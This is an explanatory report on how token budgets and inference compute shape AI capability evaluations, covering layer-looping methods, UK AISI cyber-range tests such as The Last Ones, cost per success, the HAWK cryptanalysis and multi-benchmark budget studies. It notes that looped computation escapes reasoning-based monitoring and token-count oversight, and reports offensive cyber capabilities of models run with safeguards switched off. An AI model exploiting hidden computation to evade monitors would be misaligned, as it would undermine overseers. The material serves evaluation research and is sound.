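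*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) reports large gains without training. Its method, CoLa, treats the layers of a frozen model as building blocks. For each question, a search program tries skipping or repeating groups of one to four layers, runs the model with the new sequence, and continues from the sequences that look promising. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 69.0% to 98.2% on the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), and from 12.4% to 47.8% on the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems.

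CoLa's search used the correct answer to each test question, giving a layer order a reward of 1 if the model's output matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't. The reported score counts a question as solved if the search found any order that worked. The figures therefore measure coverage and don't show that anyone could pick such an order without already knowing the answer.

On the easier half of ARC, all six models scored exactly 95.8% after the search, whether they had started at 76.0% or, like two of them, within three points of the 25% expected from guessing. If the search had brought out knowledge inside each model, the better models should have ended higher. Eleven independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 95.8% of the time. The match is a coincidence, because different layer orders are not independent guesses, but it shows how little knowledge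 such a score requires. Guessing explains less of the gain in mathematics, where the answers are not multiple choice.

A follow-up system called Polar trains a small router to predict a good layer order from the question alone, which would remove the need for an answer key. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, rebuilt the search and the router and tested them on six frozen models. The search again produced large gains, raising Qwen3-8B from 48.2% to 88.5% on the easiest mathematics problems. The researchers call this an upper bound because the search depends on the answers. The router's top prediction was the ordinary layer order for every model and question, so it did not improve accuracy.

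Polar's developers had reported a gain from their router. Westerhoff and colleagues traced it to the format of the answers. With the original prompt, the models often failed to answer in the required format, and some altered layer orders happened to correct this. Using the same altered order for every question corrected it better than the router did, and a clearer prompt removed the advantage of both. Qwen3-32B still gained ten points at the second level of difficulty from a fixed order with the clearer prompt, but only because it finished its answer before a 50-token limit cut it off.

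Two smaller effects held up. Repeating a block around layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B slightly improved the model's score on a set of knowledge questions, but the researchers picked that block because it did best of all the blocks they tried, which inflates the measured gain. Repeating blocks that spanned layer 6 ruined the model's accuracy.

The other effect matters more for testing. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked layer orders by how often they had worked on one set of questions, then tried the best five on new questions. At least one of the five gave the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 37% for five ordinary attempts with some randomness. Changing the layer order seems to make the attempts more varied, as choosing some experts at random did in mixture-of-experts models. Where a program can check the answers, this is a usable gain of about six percentage points with no change to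 the weights.

### Compute without tokens

When a model reasons in writing, a person or another model can read the steps, but a loop leaves no such text. Huginn can update a list of 5,280 numbers for each token 32 times or more before it writes the next word or piece of a word. Geiping and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some reasoning may be hard to put into words. But people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning cannot see this part of the work, and it would be missing from any reasoning logs a regulator wants developers to keep.

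Researchers can apply the output layer to the state after each loop to see which token the model would have predicted at that point, though this doesn't show the reasons for the prediction. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied this kind of probe to Huginn as it did arithmetic and found little evidence of an orderly hidden chain of steps, though the method could have missed one. When the researchers stopped Huginn from writing out its reasoning on GSM8K, extra loops did not make up for the loss, so in this model, at least, hidden computation has not replaced written reasoning. A model can also combine the two. LoopCoder-v2's two-loop version scored 35.4% on a set of programming problems, and a variant trained to write out its reasoning scored 62.3%.

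Counting tokens also fails to measure the extra computation. If a tester gives Huginn a budget of 100,000 tokens, the run uses about 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP with eight loops and 10^16 with 32, but the log records 100,000 tokens either way. The loops don't take up room in the context, the text the model can process at once, so the run would not reach the context limit any sooner. Estimating compute from the model's size gives 2 × 3.5 billion weights, or 7 billion FLOP per token, which is one fourteenth of the actual figure at 32 loops.

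With adaptive models, the tester can't correct for this with a constant multiplier, because the number of loops varies by token. The tester could detect the extra loops in Huginn from its running time, since its output slows almost exactly in proportion to its compute, but not in LoopCoder-v2, which runs its loops in parallel and takes little longer than a single pass. The tester therefore needs a record of the loops or of the total FLOP, which only the developer can provide for a closed model.

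The gap has mattered little so far, because the largest looped model in these studies has 8 billion weights and the gains from extra loops level off or reverse within the tested range. A developer who overcame the instability at high loop counts could raise a model's score at run time without changing any token budget in the test report.

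## UK government cyber tests at larger token budgets

For most leading models, the token budget is still the main limit that an outside tester sets. The clearest evidence that testers had been setting it too low comes from AISI, which tests how well models can attack computer systems. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a weakness in an isolated system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A program can then check whether the model retrieved the right text.

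In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an experiment with Irregular, a company that runs similar tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the agent's loop. Each used some of its own private tasks to compare models released in November 2025 with earlier models. When an agent's history grew too long for the model to process at once, software condensed it so the agent could continue.

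The 50-million-token budget counts both what the model reads and what it writes, as McFadyen and colleagues explain in a later paper that uses AISI's data. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so with a history of 100,000 tokens it would use up the budget in 500 turns even if it wrote very little.

Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each model improved with its weights frozen, and only the differences between models at the same budget come from new training.

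Even at the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on most hard ones and close to $100 on a few. The expense comes from repeating runs, since five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model at $10 a run.

AISI lists several limits to these findings. All the tasks were cyber tasks, and METR's results suggested that the gains might not continue at high budgets for all software engineering. The experiment could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold, the software that runs the agent, although the older and newer models used the same type of scaffold. AISI also did too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. The post's example of a model going from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at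 50 million is hypothetical.

By June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues had results for ten models on 71 of AISI's tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. A model counted as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. This threshold was easy to meet, since with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would be enough. The finding therefore rules out a flat curve but doesn't show that the models had much left to gain.

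The software also told the models whether they had succeeded, so they knew when to keep trying. Real attackers can usually tell this too.

### Cost per success

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget B:

success rate ≈ a + b log₂ B

Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, b. Suppose that going from 10 million to 50 million tokens adds eight points. Gaining the next eight would then take a budget of 250 million tokens, and the eight after that 1.25 billion. The line has to flatten eventually, since no score can pass 100%. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern on four benchmarks between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. Agents kept improving, but their later gains were at most proportional to the logarithm of compute.

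Whether a low success rate is reassuring depends on what each attempt costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

The expected cost of a success equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. On one of Irregular's tasks, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost about $3.81 / 0.017 = $224. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 1.7% success rate looks like near-total failure. On a harder task, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success.

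The measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing by failing. It is less informative about an attack on a single well-guarded system, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders. Prices also fall over time, so Irregular suggests that testers report token counts as well. If a model never solves a task, they should report how much they spent before giving up. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) argue in *Beyond Success Rate* that, for both attack and defence, tests with generous budgets are useful but incomplete, because every step in a real operation uses up budget.

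Cost per success changes with the budget allowed for each run. Take an imaginary task on which success begins at 1 million tokens and rises by four percentage points with each doubling. Tokens cost $1 per million, and for simplicity every run uses its whole budget:

| Token budget per run | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 2% | $1.40 | $70 |
| 2 million | 4% | $2 | $50 |
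| 4 million | 8% | $4 | $50 |
| 16 million | 16% | $16 | $100 |
| 64 million | 24% | $64 | $267 |

Raising the token budget at first lowers the cost per success, because more runs succeed. After that, the cost per success rises, because most of the extra money goes on runs that will fail anyway. The curves measured by AISI and Irregular followed this pattern, and AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget that is neither too small nor wasteful.

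That advice has a drawback if the success rate rises with the logarithm of the token budget. If B₀ is the budget at which successes begin, the number of tokens used per success is roughly proportional to B / log(B/B₀), which is lowest when B is about 2.7 times B₀. In the example, that is 2.7 million tokens, where the model succeeds less than 6% of the time. A tester who stopped there would miss most of the 24% success rate that the model reaches at 64 million. The low point is a good guide to how few tokens an attacker could use per success, but it doesn't show the most the model can do. Averaging across tasks makes this worse, because the easy tasks determine the low point and the hardest ones may need far more tokens to be solved at all.

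### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. To test a long operation, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from first access to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results with up to 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

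No model that AISI had tested by July could complete the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks. The average number of steps completed rose over the whole range of budgets, and the gain looks sudden only when the sole measure is whether the model finishes. Because the attack is a long chain of steps, a model can make steady progress for tens of millions of tokens before it has any chance of finishing.

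Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint (saved version of the weights) of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that the new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, while the earlier checkpoint had never finished it. The token budget had not grown, so these gains came from the changed weights, though with only ten runs per result, the rise on The Last Ones could also be partly luck.

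McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer checkpoint's progress levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average number of steps but short of all 32. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, at a much lower point. More tokens would probably have helped neither model much in this setup, and Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The three tested models released between these two were still improving at the token limit.

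Other models soon caught up. By August 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten runs, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI's joint report with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished in one of ten runs.

Almost anyone can afford a 100-million-token run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. The cheaper models got less far, though GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

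The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. Nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers included a route to full control. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This difference is between models, so it can't be attributed to a larger budget.

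### How the budget changes the time horizon

AISI also measures cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. It gives each capture-the-flag task an estimate of how long a human expert would take. For over a third of the tasks, it timed experts, and for the rest it relied on expert estimates. It then fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. A standard form is

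P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/t₅₀)^b)

where t is the human time, t₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the t at which P is 0.8, which works out as t₅₀ × 4^(−1/b). If t₅₀ is eight hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is only two hours.

The token budget enters through what counts as a success. If a run finds the flag after 20 million tokens, it counts as a failure at a budget of 2.5 million and as a success at 50 million. AISI reports these estimates for the 80% horizon:

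| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Current frontier, July 2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra compute. AISI had earlier estimated, at 2.5 million tokens, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months.

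The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in the set, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May, AISI had written that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. The 50-million-token cap still limits the models, but it leaves few failures for fitting the curve.

The two-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with the May results. Even with only 2.5 million tokens, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Perhaps the July estimate comes from the fitted trend, which both models had far exceeded. The rise from 40 minutes to four hours is better evidence, because both values fall well inside the range of tasks AISI tested.

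Lyptus Research, a separate safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that two models had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. The second attempt may account for some of that rise, since the model might have passed some of those tasks on a retry with the original budget.

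### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's finding that agents need more compute for tasks that take people longer comes from 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software engineering tasks. For each one, AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. It compared these with human completion times and found a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α

The constant c is the number of tokens needed for a task that takes a person one unit of time. The exponent α was between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens if α is 0.7, and ten times as many if α is 1.0.

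To see what this means for a cap, suppose a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens:

| Human time | Tokens if α = 0.7 | Tokens if α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 hour | 88,000 | 300,000 |
| 8 hours | 380,000 | 2.4 million |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 6 million |

With α at 1.0, a cap of 2.5 million tokens is enough for a full attempt at any task of up to about eight hours and 20 minutes. The model cannot complete a longer task, however capable it is.

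AISI also gives rough examples of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than its fitted exponent implies. Going from a thousand tokens to a million while human time rises 60-fold would need an exponent of about 1.7. The May results are closer to the fitted exponent, since Mythos Preview could complete eight-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens. But The Last Ones, which needed at least 30 million tokens for about 20 hours of human work, fits the rough examples better. AISI notes that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, so neither the exponent nor the examples can safely be used to set a budget for a particular task.

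Under the power law, a model with 20 times the tokens should be able to attempt tasks at least 20 times as long, but AISI's estimated frontier time horizon rose only about sevenfold, from two hours to 14. This is probably because models can get stuck even when they have plenty of tokens left.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted agents' token use on 500 software tasks, which is some evidence against a close link between human effort and token use. But experts rated only three of those tasks as taking more than four hours, and a relationship that is clear between one minute and 12 hours can easily disappear within a narrower range. The study also counted all the tokens agents used, including wasted ones, while AISI looked at the fewest tokens needed to succeed. Human time probably predicts roughly how many tokens a task needs,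 but it is little help in predicting which of two one-hour tasks will need more.

AISI has checked the relationship only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and expects it may change as models improve. If newer models need fewer tokens for the same work, an old token cap will cut off fewer of the old tasks, but it will still cut off the longest new ones.

### The HAWK attack

Test budgets look small compared with what a well-funded team may spend on a single problem. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version,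 the expected amount of computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no real system used HAWK.

The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of model use. That would pay for about 10,000 of AISI's average capture-the-flag runs, or nearly 1,200 attempts at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6. A tester who allows $10 or even $85 per attempt learns little about what a model could do with a thousand times as much.

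For HAWK, though, Anthropic reports only one successful project at one budget, so the result shouldn't be treated as another point on a capability curve. Anthropic gives no results at $1,000 or $10,000, so the attack might have been possible for far less. It also gives no success rate, so the cost per success is unknown. If one such project in ten succeeded, the cost per success would be $1 million. HAWK can't be placed on AISI's power law either, because there is no estimate of how long a human expert would have needed to find the same attack.

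One researcher also worked with the model throughout. Several copies of Mythos Preview shared the work, and the researcher occasionally gave them advice, for example on keeping track of ideas or on which software libraries to use. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and Anthropic describes the guidance as nontechnical. The central mathematical idea therefore seems to have come from the model. But without a run in which nobody intervened, it is impossible to know whether the model would have found the attack alone or spent the same $100,000 on ideas that failed.

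Anthropic's other main result suggests that even nontechnical guidance can greatly affect what a model achieves. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, again for about $100,000. At first it made no serious attempt because it judged the problem hopeless. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Mythos Preview then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and began to find some. Over the next three days, it used several hundred million tokens and received only three more substantive messages, two of which mainly told it to keep aiming for a hard, original result. A larger budget under the first instructions might have produced nothing, and a tester could easily have mistaken that failure for the limit of the model's ability.

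## Seven benchmarks tested across a range of budgets

Hacking suits long runs unusually well, because an agent can try an idea and immediately see whether it worked. To find out how far AISI's cyber results apply to other work, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five more benchmarks and analysed the results alongside AISI's data from its capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Newer models have since outperformed them all, so the shapes of the curves will stay relevant longer than the scores.

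TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam has specialist questions from many academic fields. The researchers dropped its multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by trying every option. HealthBench tests replies in medical conversations, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, grades them against criteria written by doctors.

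Every model ran in the same simple agent software at high reasoning effort. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it (context compaction). The model could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one the software prompted it to refine the answer or try something quite different. The software ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row.

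Each model ran ten times on each task. In five runs it had oracle feedback, which means the software reported whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers compared the score at their largest budget with the score at a budget typical of published tests. Published limits for the two software benchmarks are in minutes or turns, so they estimated how many tokens their own runs had used by that point. This gave a range, and they measured the gain from its upper end. The numbers after ± show the variation between models, and the last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

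| | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
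| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks would rise little beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, that depends on which budget counts as typical. The 1.3-point gain came from only 37% more tokens, and at that rate a tenfold increase would add about nine points, more than on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The budget treated as typical, 7.3 million tokens, corresponds to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, but half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less, so most published runs probably stop closer to 1 million tokens.

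This largely explains why AISI reported a much bigger gain on the same two benchmarks. It wrote in its blog post that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The paper's measurements start at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of that improvement has happened.

The 25% is probably also a relative increase. The post gives about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam, which can't be an average gain in percentage points because the paper's average gain is only 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. On TerminalBench, a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise of about 13 points, from 53% to the final score of about 66%. That fits with the gain of nine points per tenfold increase near the top of the curve, since these curves usually flatten as they rise.

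The FrontierMath result rests on 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Running each problem ten times makes the scores more precise but doesn't show how the models would score on other problems. The problems are also public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. The two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones mostly kept improving, which helps explain why the spread is nearly as large as the gain.

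### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher than an older one by solving tasks the older one never could, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by using fewer tokens and so finishing before the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs for them.

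They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how each measure changed from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty:

| | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
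| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

The researchers attribute the progress mainly to reach and reliability. Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, and on three of them both improved mostly on the harder tasks. Efficiency mattered too, especially in hacking. A model that needs a quarter as many tokens as its predecessor gets about as much from a fixed budget as the predecessor would from a budget four times larger.

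A more efficient model can use more tokens per solution on average because it also solves harder tasks. Suppose an old model solves only an easy task, using 100,000 tokens. A new model solves it with 50,000 and also solves a hard task with 1 million. The new model averages 525,000 tokens per solution, about five times the old model's figure, even though it used half as many tokens on the task both can solve. To account for this effect, the researchers repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on the four benchmarks that had shown them, although the saving on hacking tasks shrank from 75% to 60%.

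AISI argues that fixed budgets understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, because tasks newly within reach tend to be hard and to need many tokens. The evidence is strong for hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in budget once they had begun to solve tasks. The relationship was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

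### Knowing when an answer is right

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five of the new benchmarks. The table shows how many points they gained between the first submission and the best result they reached:

| | Without feedback | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
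| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The difference between the columns was statistically clear only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model with five candidate answers can submit them one after another until the software accepts one. Models took 12 or 13 submissions to achieve most of their gain there, compared with three on FrontierMath. Some of the improvement therefore comes from extra guesses, whereas published tests allow only one answer.

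Oracle feedback is realistic for hacking and formal proofs. But a doctor asking a model for advice has no such feedback, and neither does a programmer who hasn't yet written the kind of tests SWE-Bench Pro uses for scoring.

Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong one. Brown and colleagues call this measure coverage. In a second analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, which is closer to ordinary use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The paper reports no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. That can be true only of the last answer, since the same runs gained 12.7 points after the first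 one. A small pilot suggested that a separate model could often pick out a good answer from the set, so part of the lost score may be recoverable.

### One long run or ten short ones

The experiments so far gave all the tokens to one run. McFadyen and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if they had divided the largest budget equally among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded:

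| | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget helps only when each share is big enough for a serious attempt. If 219,000 tokens are split across ten runs at Humanity's Last Exam, each run gets about 22,000, enough to think through a question once. A software task may need a million tokens just to explore the code, make a change and test it. If a task takes at least 3 million tokens, one run of 10 million can solve it, but ten runs of 1 million cannot.

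On every benchmark, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across runs, probably because they make better use of a long run and abandon fewer good approaches. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models scored lower with ten runs than with one. For such models, a tester who relies on many short attempts could miss abilities that a single long attempt would show.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench is less trustworthy than the others. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it earned at least 38% of the available points, but the automatic grader, GPT-4o-mini, is noisy. On replies where two stronger models roughly agreed about the score, its scores differed from theirs with a standard deviation of 24 points. The paper argues that these errors cancel out because the scores are too low as often as they are too high. That is true of an average, but here one high score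 out of ten was enough. A reply that deserves 20% would pass by mistake about 23% of the time, and if the errors were independent, at least one of ten such replies would pass 92% of the time. The errors were partly shared between replies to the same question, so the true effect is smaller, but it could still account for much of the gain.

The Humanity's Last Exam result is much less vulnerable to this problem. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers there, an error rate that would add at most about half a percentage point over ten attempts.

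### Software tasks that level off

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is some of the best evidence that bigger budgets can stop helping. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt on its software tasks, the most it had used until then. The model used the budget productively, but the benefit beyond 5 million tokens was modest, and METR concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to do better with more tokens.

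METR drew these curves by cutting off long runs after the fact and counting any run unfinished at the cutoff as a failure. Some curves rose slightly at the end because the software reminds the model to submit its work when its tokens are nearly gone. A run cut off at 5 million tokens had not received that reminder, so the model would probably have done a little better with a real 5-million-token budget. This makes the case for a plateau slightly stronger.

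By contrast, the closely related GPT-5.1 Codex was still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks, so the plateau seems to depend on the tasks and the setup as much as on the model. Most of METR's tasks would take a person hours at most, and more tokens don't help on the shorter ones that a model has already finished.

A curve can also flatten because the agent stops working. In McFadyen and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro runs without feedback, 92% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% used all 30 million tokens. With oracle feedback, 0.3% used them all. Few runs reached the extra 14 million tokens, so those tokens could hardly have raised the score much. On TerminalBench, where scores were still rising, 34% of the runs without feedback ran out of tokens.

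Different software might get better results from the same model. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a blog post by METR staff, gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. A single attempt usually levels off, but the best score among several attempts kept rising as METR added attempts, without the slowdown its staff had expected. Because RE-Bench lets an agent see its score as it works, a simple program could start one attempt after another and keep the best. The post also mentions PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a small model. Several stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

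### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, tests much longer software projects. The model has to recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original program, and check its own version against a set of visible tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden so that a model can't pass by memorising outputs. A model solves a task only if its program passes every test.

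The original study allowed 1 billion tokens for most attempts, 20 times the limit in AISI's capture-the-flag tests. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, one short of a full solution under the benchmark's rule. At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*.

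These results show that a model can work usefully for far longer than METR's 5-million-token plateau would suggest. They are weaker evidence of how much each extra token helps, because a completed run gives a result at only one budget. The target programs are open source, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI found that models recreated some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised, but it couldn't rule out some benefit from memorisation.

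Time limits may now stop such runs before token limits do. The 19-day, $2,600 run in The Decoder's headline would have exceeded the leaderboard's seven-day limit.

### Estimating an expensive run from cheaper ones

Estimates of what long runs cost vary widely. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) puts a 100-million-token run on AISI's cyber range at $3,000 with GPT-5.5 and $5,000 with Claude Mythos. AISI's own figure was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Much of the difference is probably because the higher estimate prices every token at $30 or $50 per million, while most of an agent's tokens come from rereading its own history, which is much cheaper than writing. Even at the lower price, running hundreds of tasks several times each would be expensive, and AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs.

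The problem is easiest for separate attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given benchmark problem in one attempt, the expected score after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the benchmark problems. Those with a very small p are the difficult part. After ten attempts, one with a 1-in-1,000 chance looks the same as one that the model can never solve, but within 10,000 attempts the model will almost certainly solve the first.

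*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between 10 and 1,000 samples to predict scores at up to 10,000 attempts. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes worked badly and often predicted that the model would solve more than 100% of the problems. Another method modelled the chances of success with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and adjusted how samples were divided among the problems as results came in. Its predictions were the closest to the true scores in mathematics, programming and a test of harmful requests.

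When each attempt is a single long run, testers who set a budget can't see how long the unfinished runs would have taken. Suppose five runs would succeed after 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20 million tokens, and the tester stops them all at 5 million. The three that finish take 2 million on average, but the average for all five would have been 6.8 million. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) borrows methods from medical survival studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. It records runs like the last two as "more than 5 million", lets some runs continue on a limited extra budget, and uses the results to set an upper bound on the effort a new task will need.

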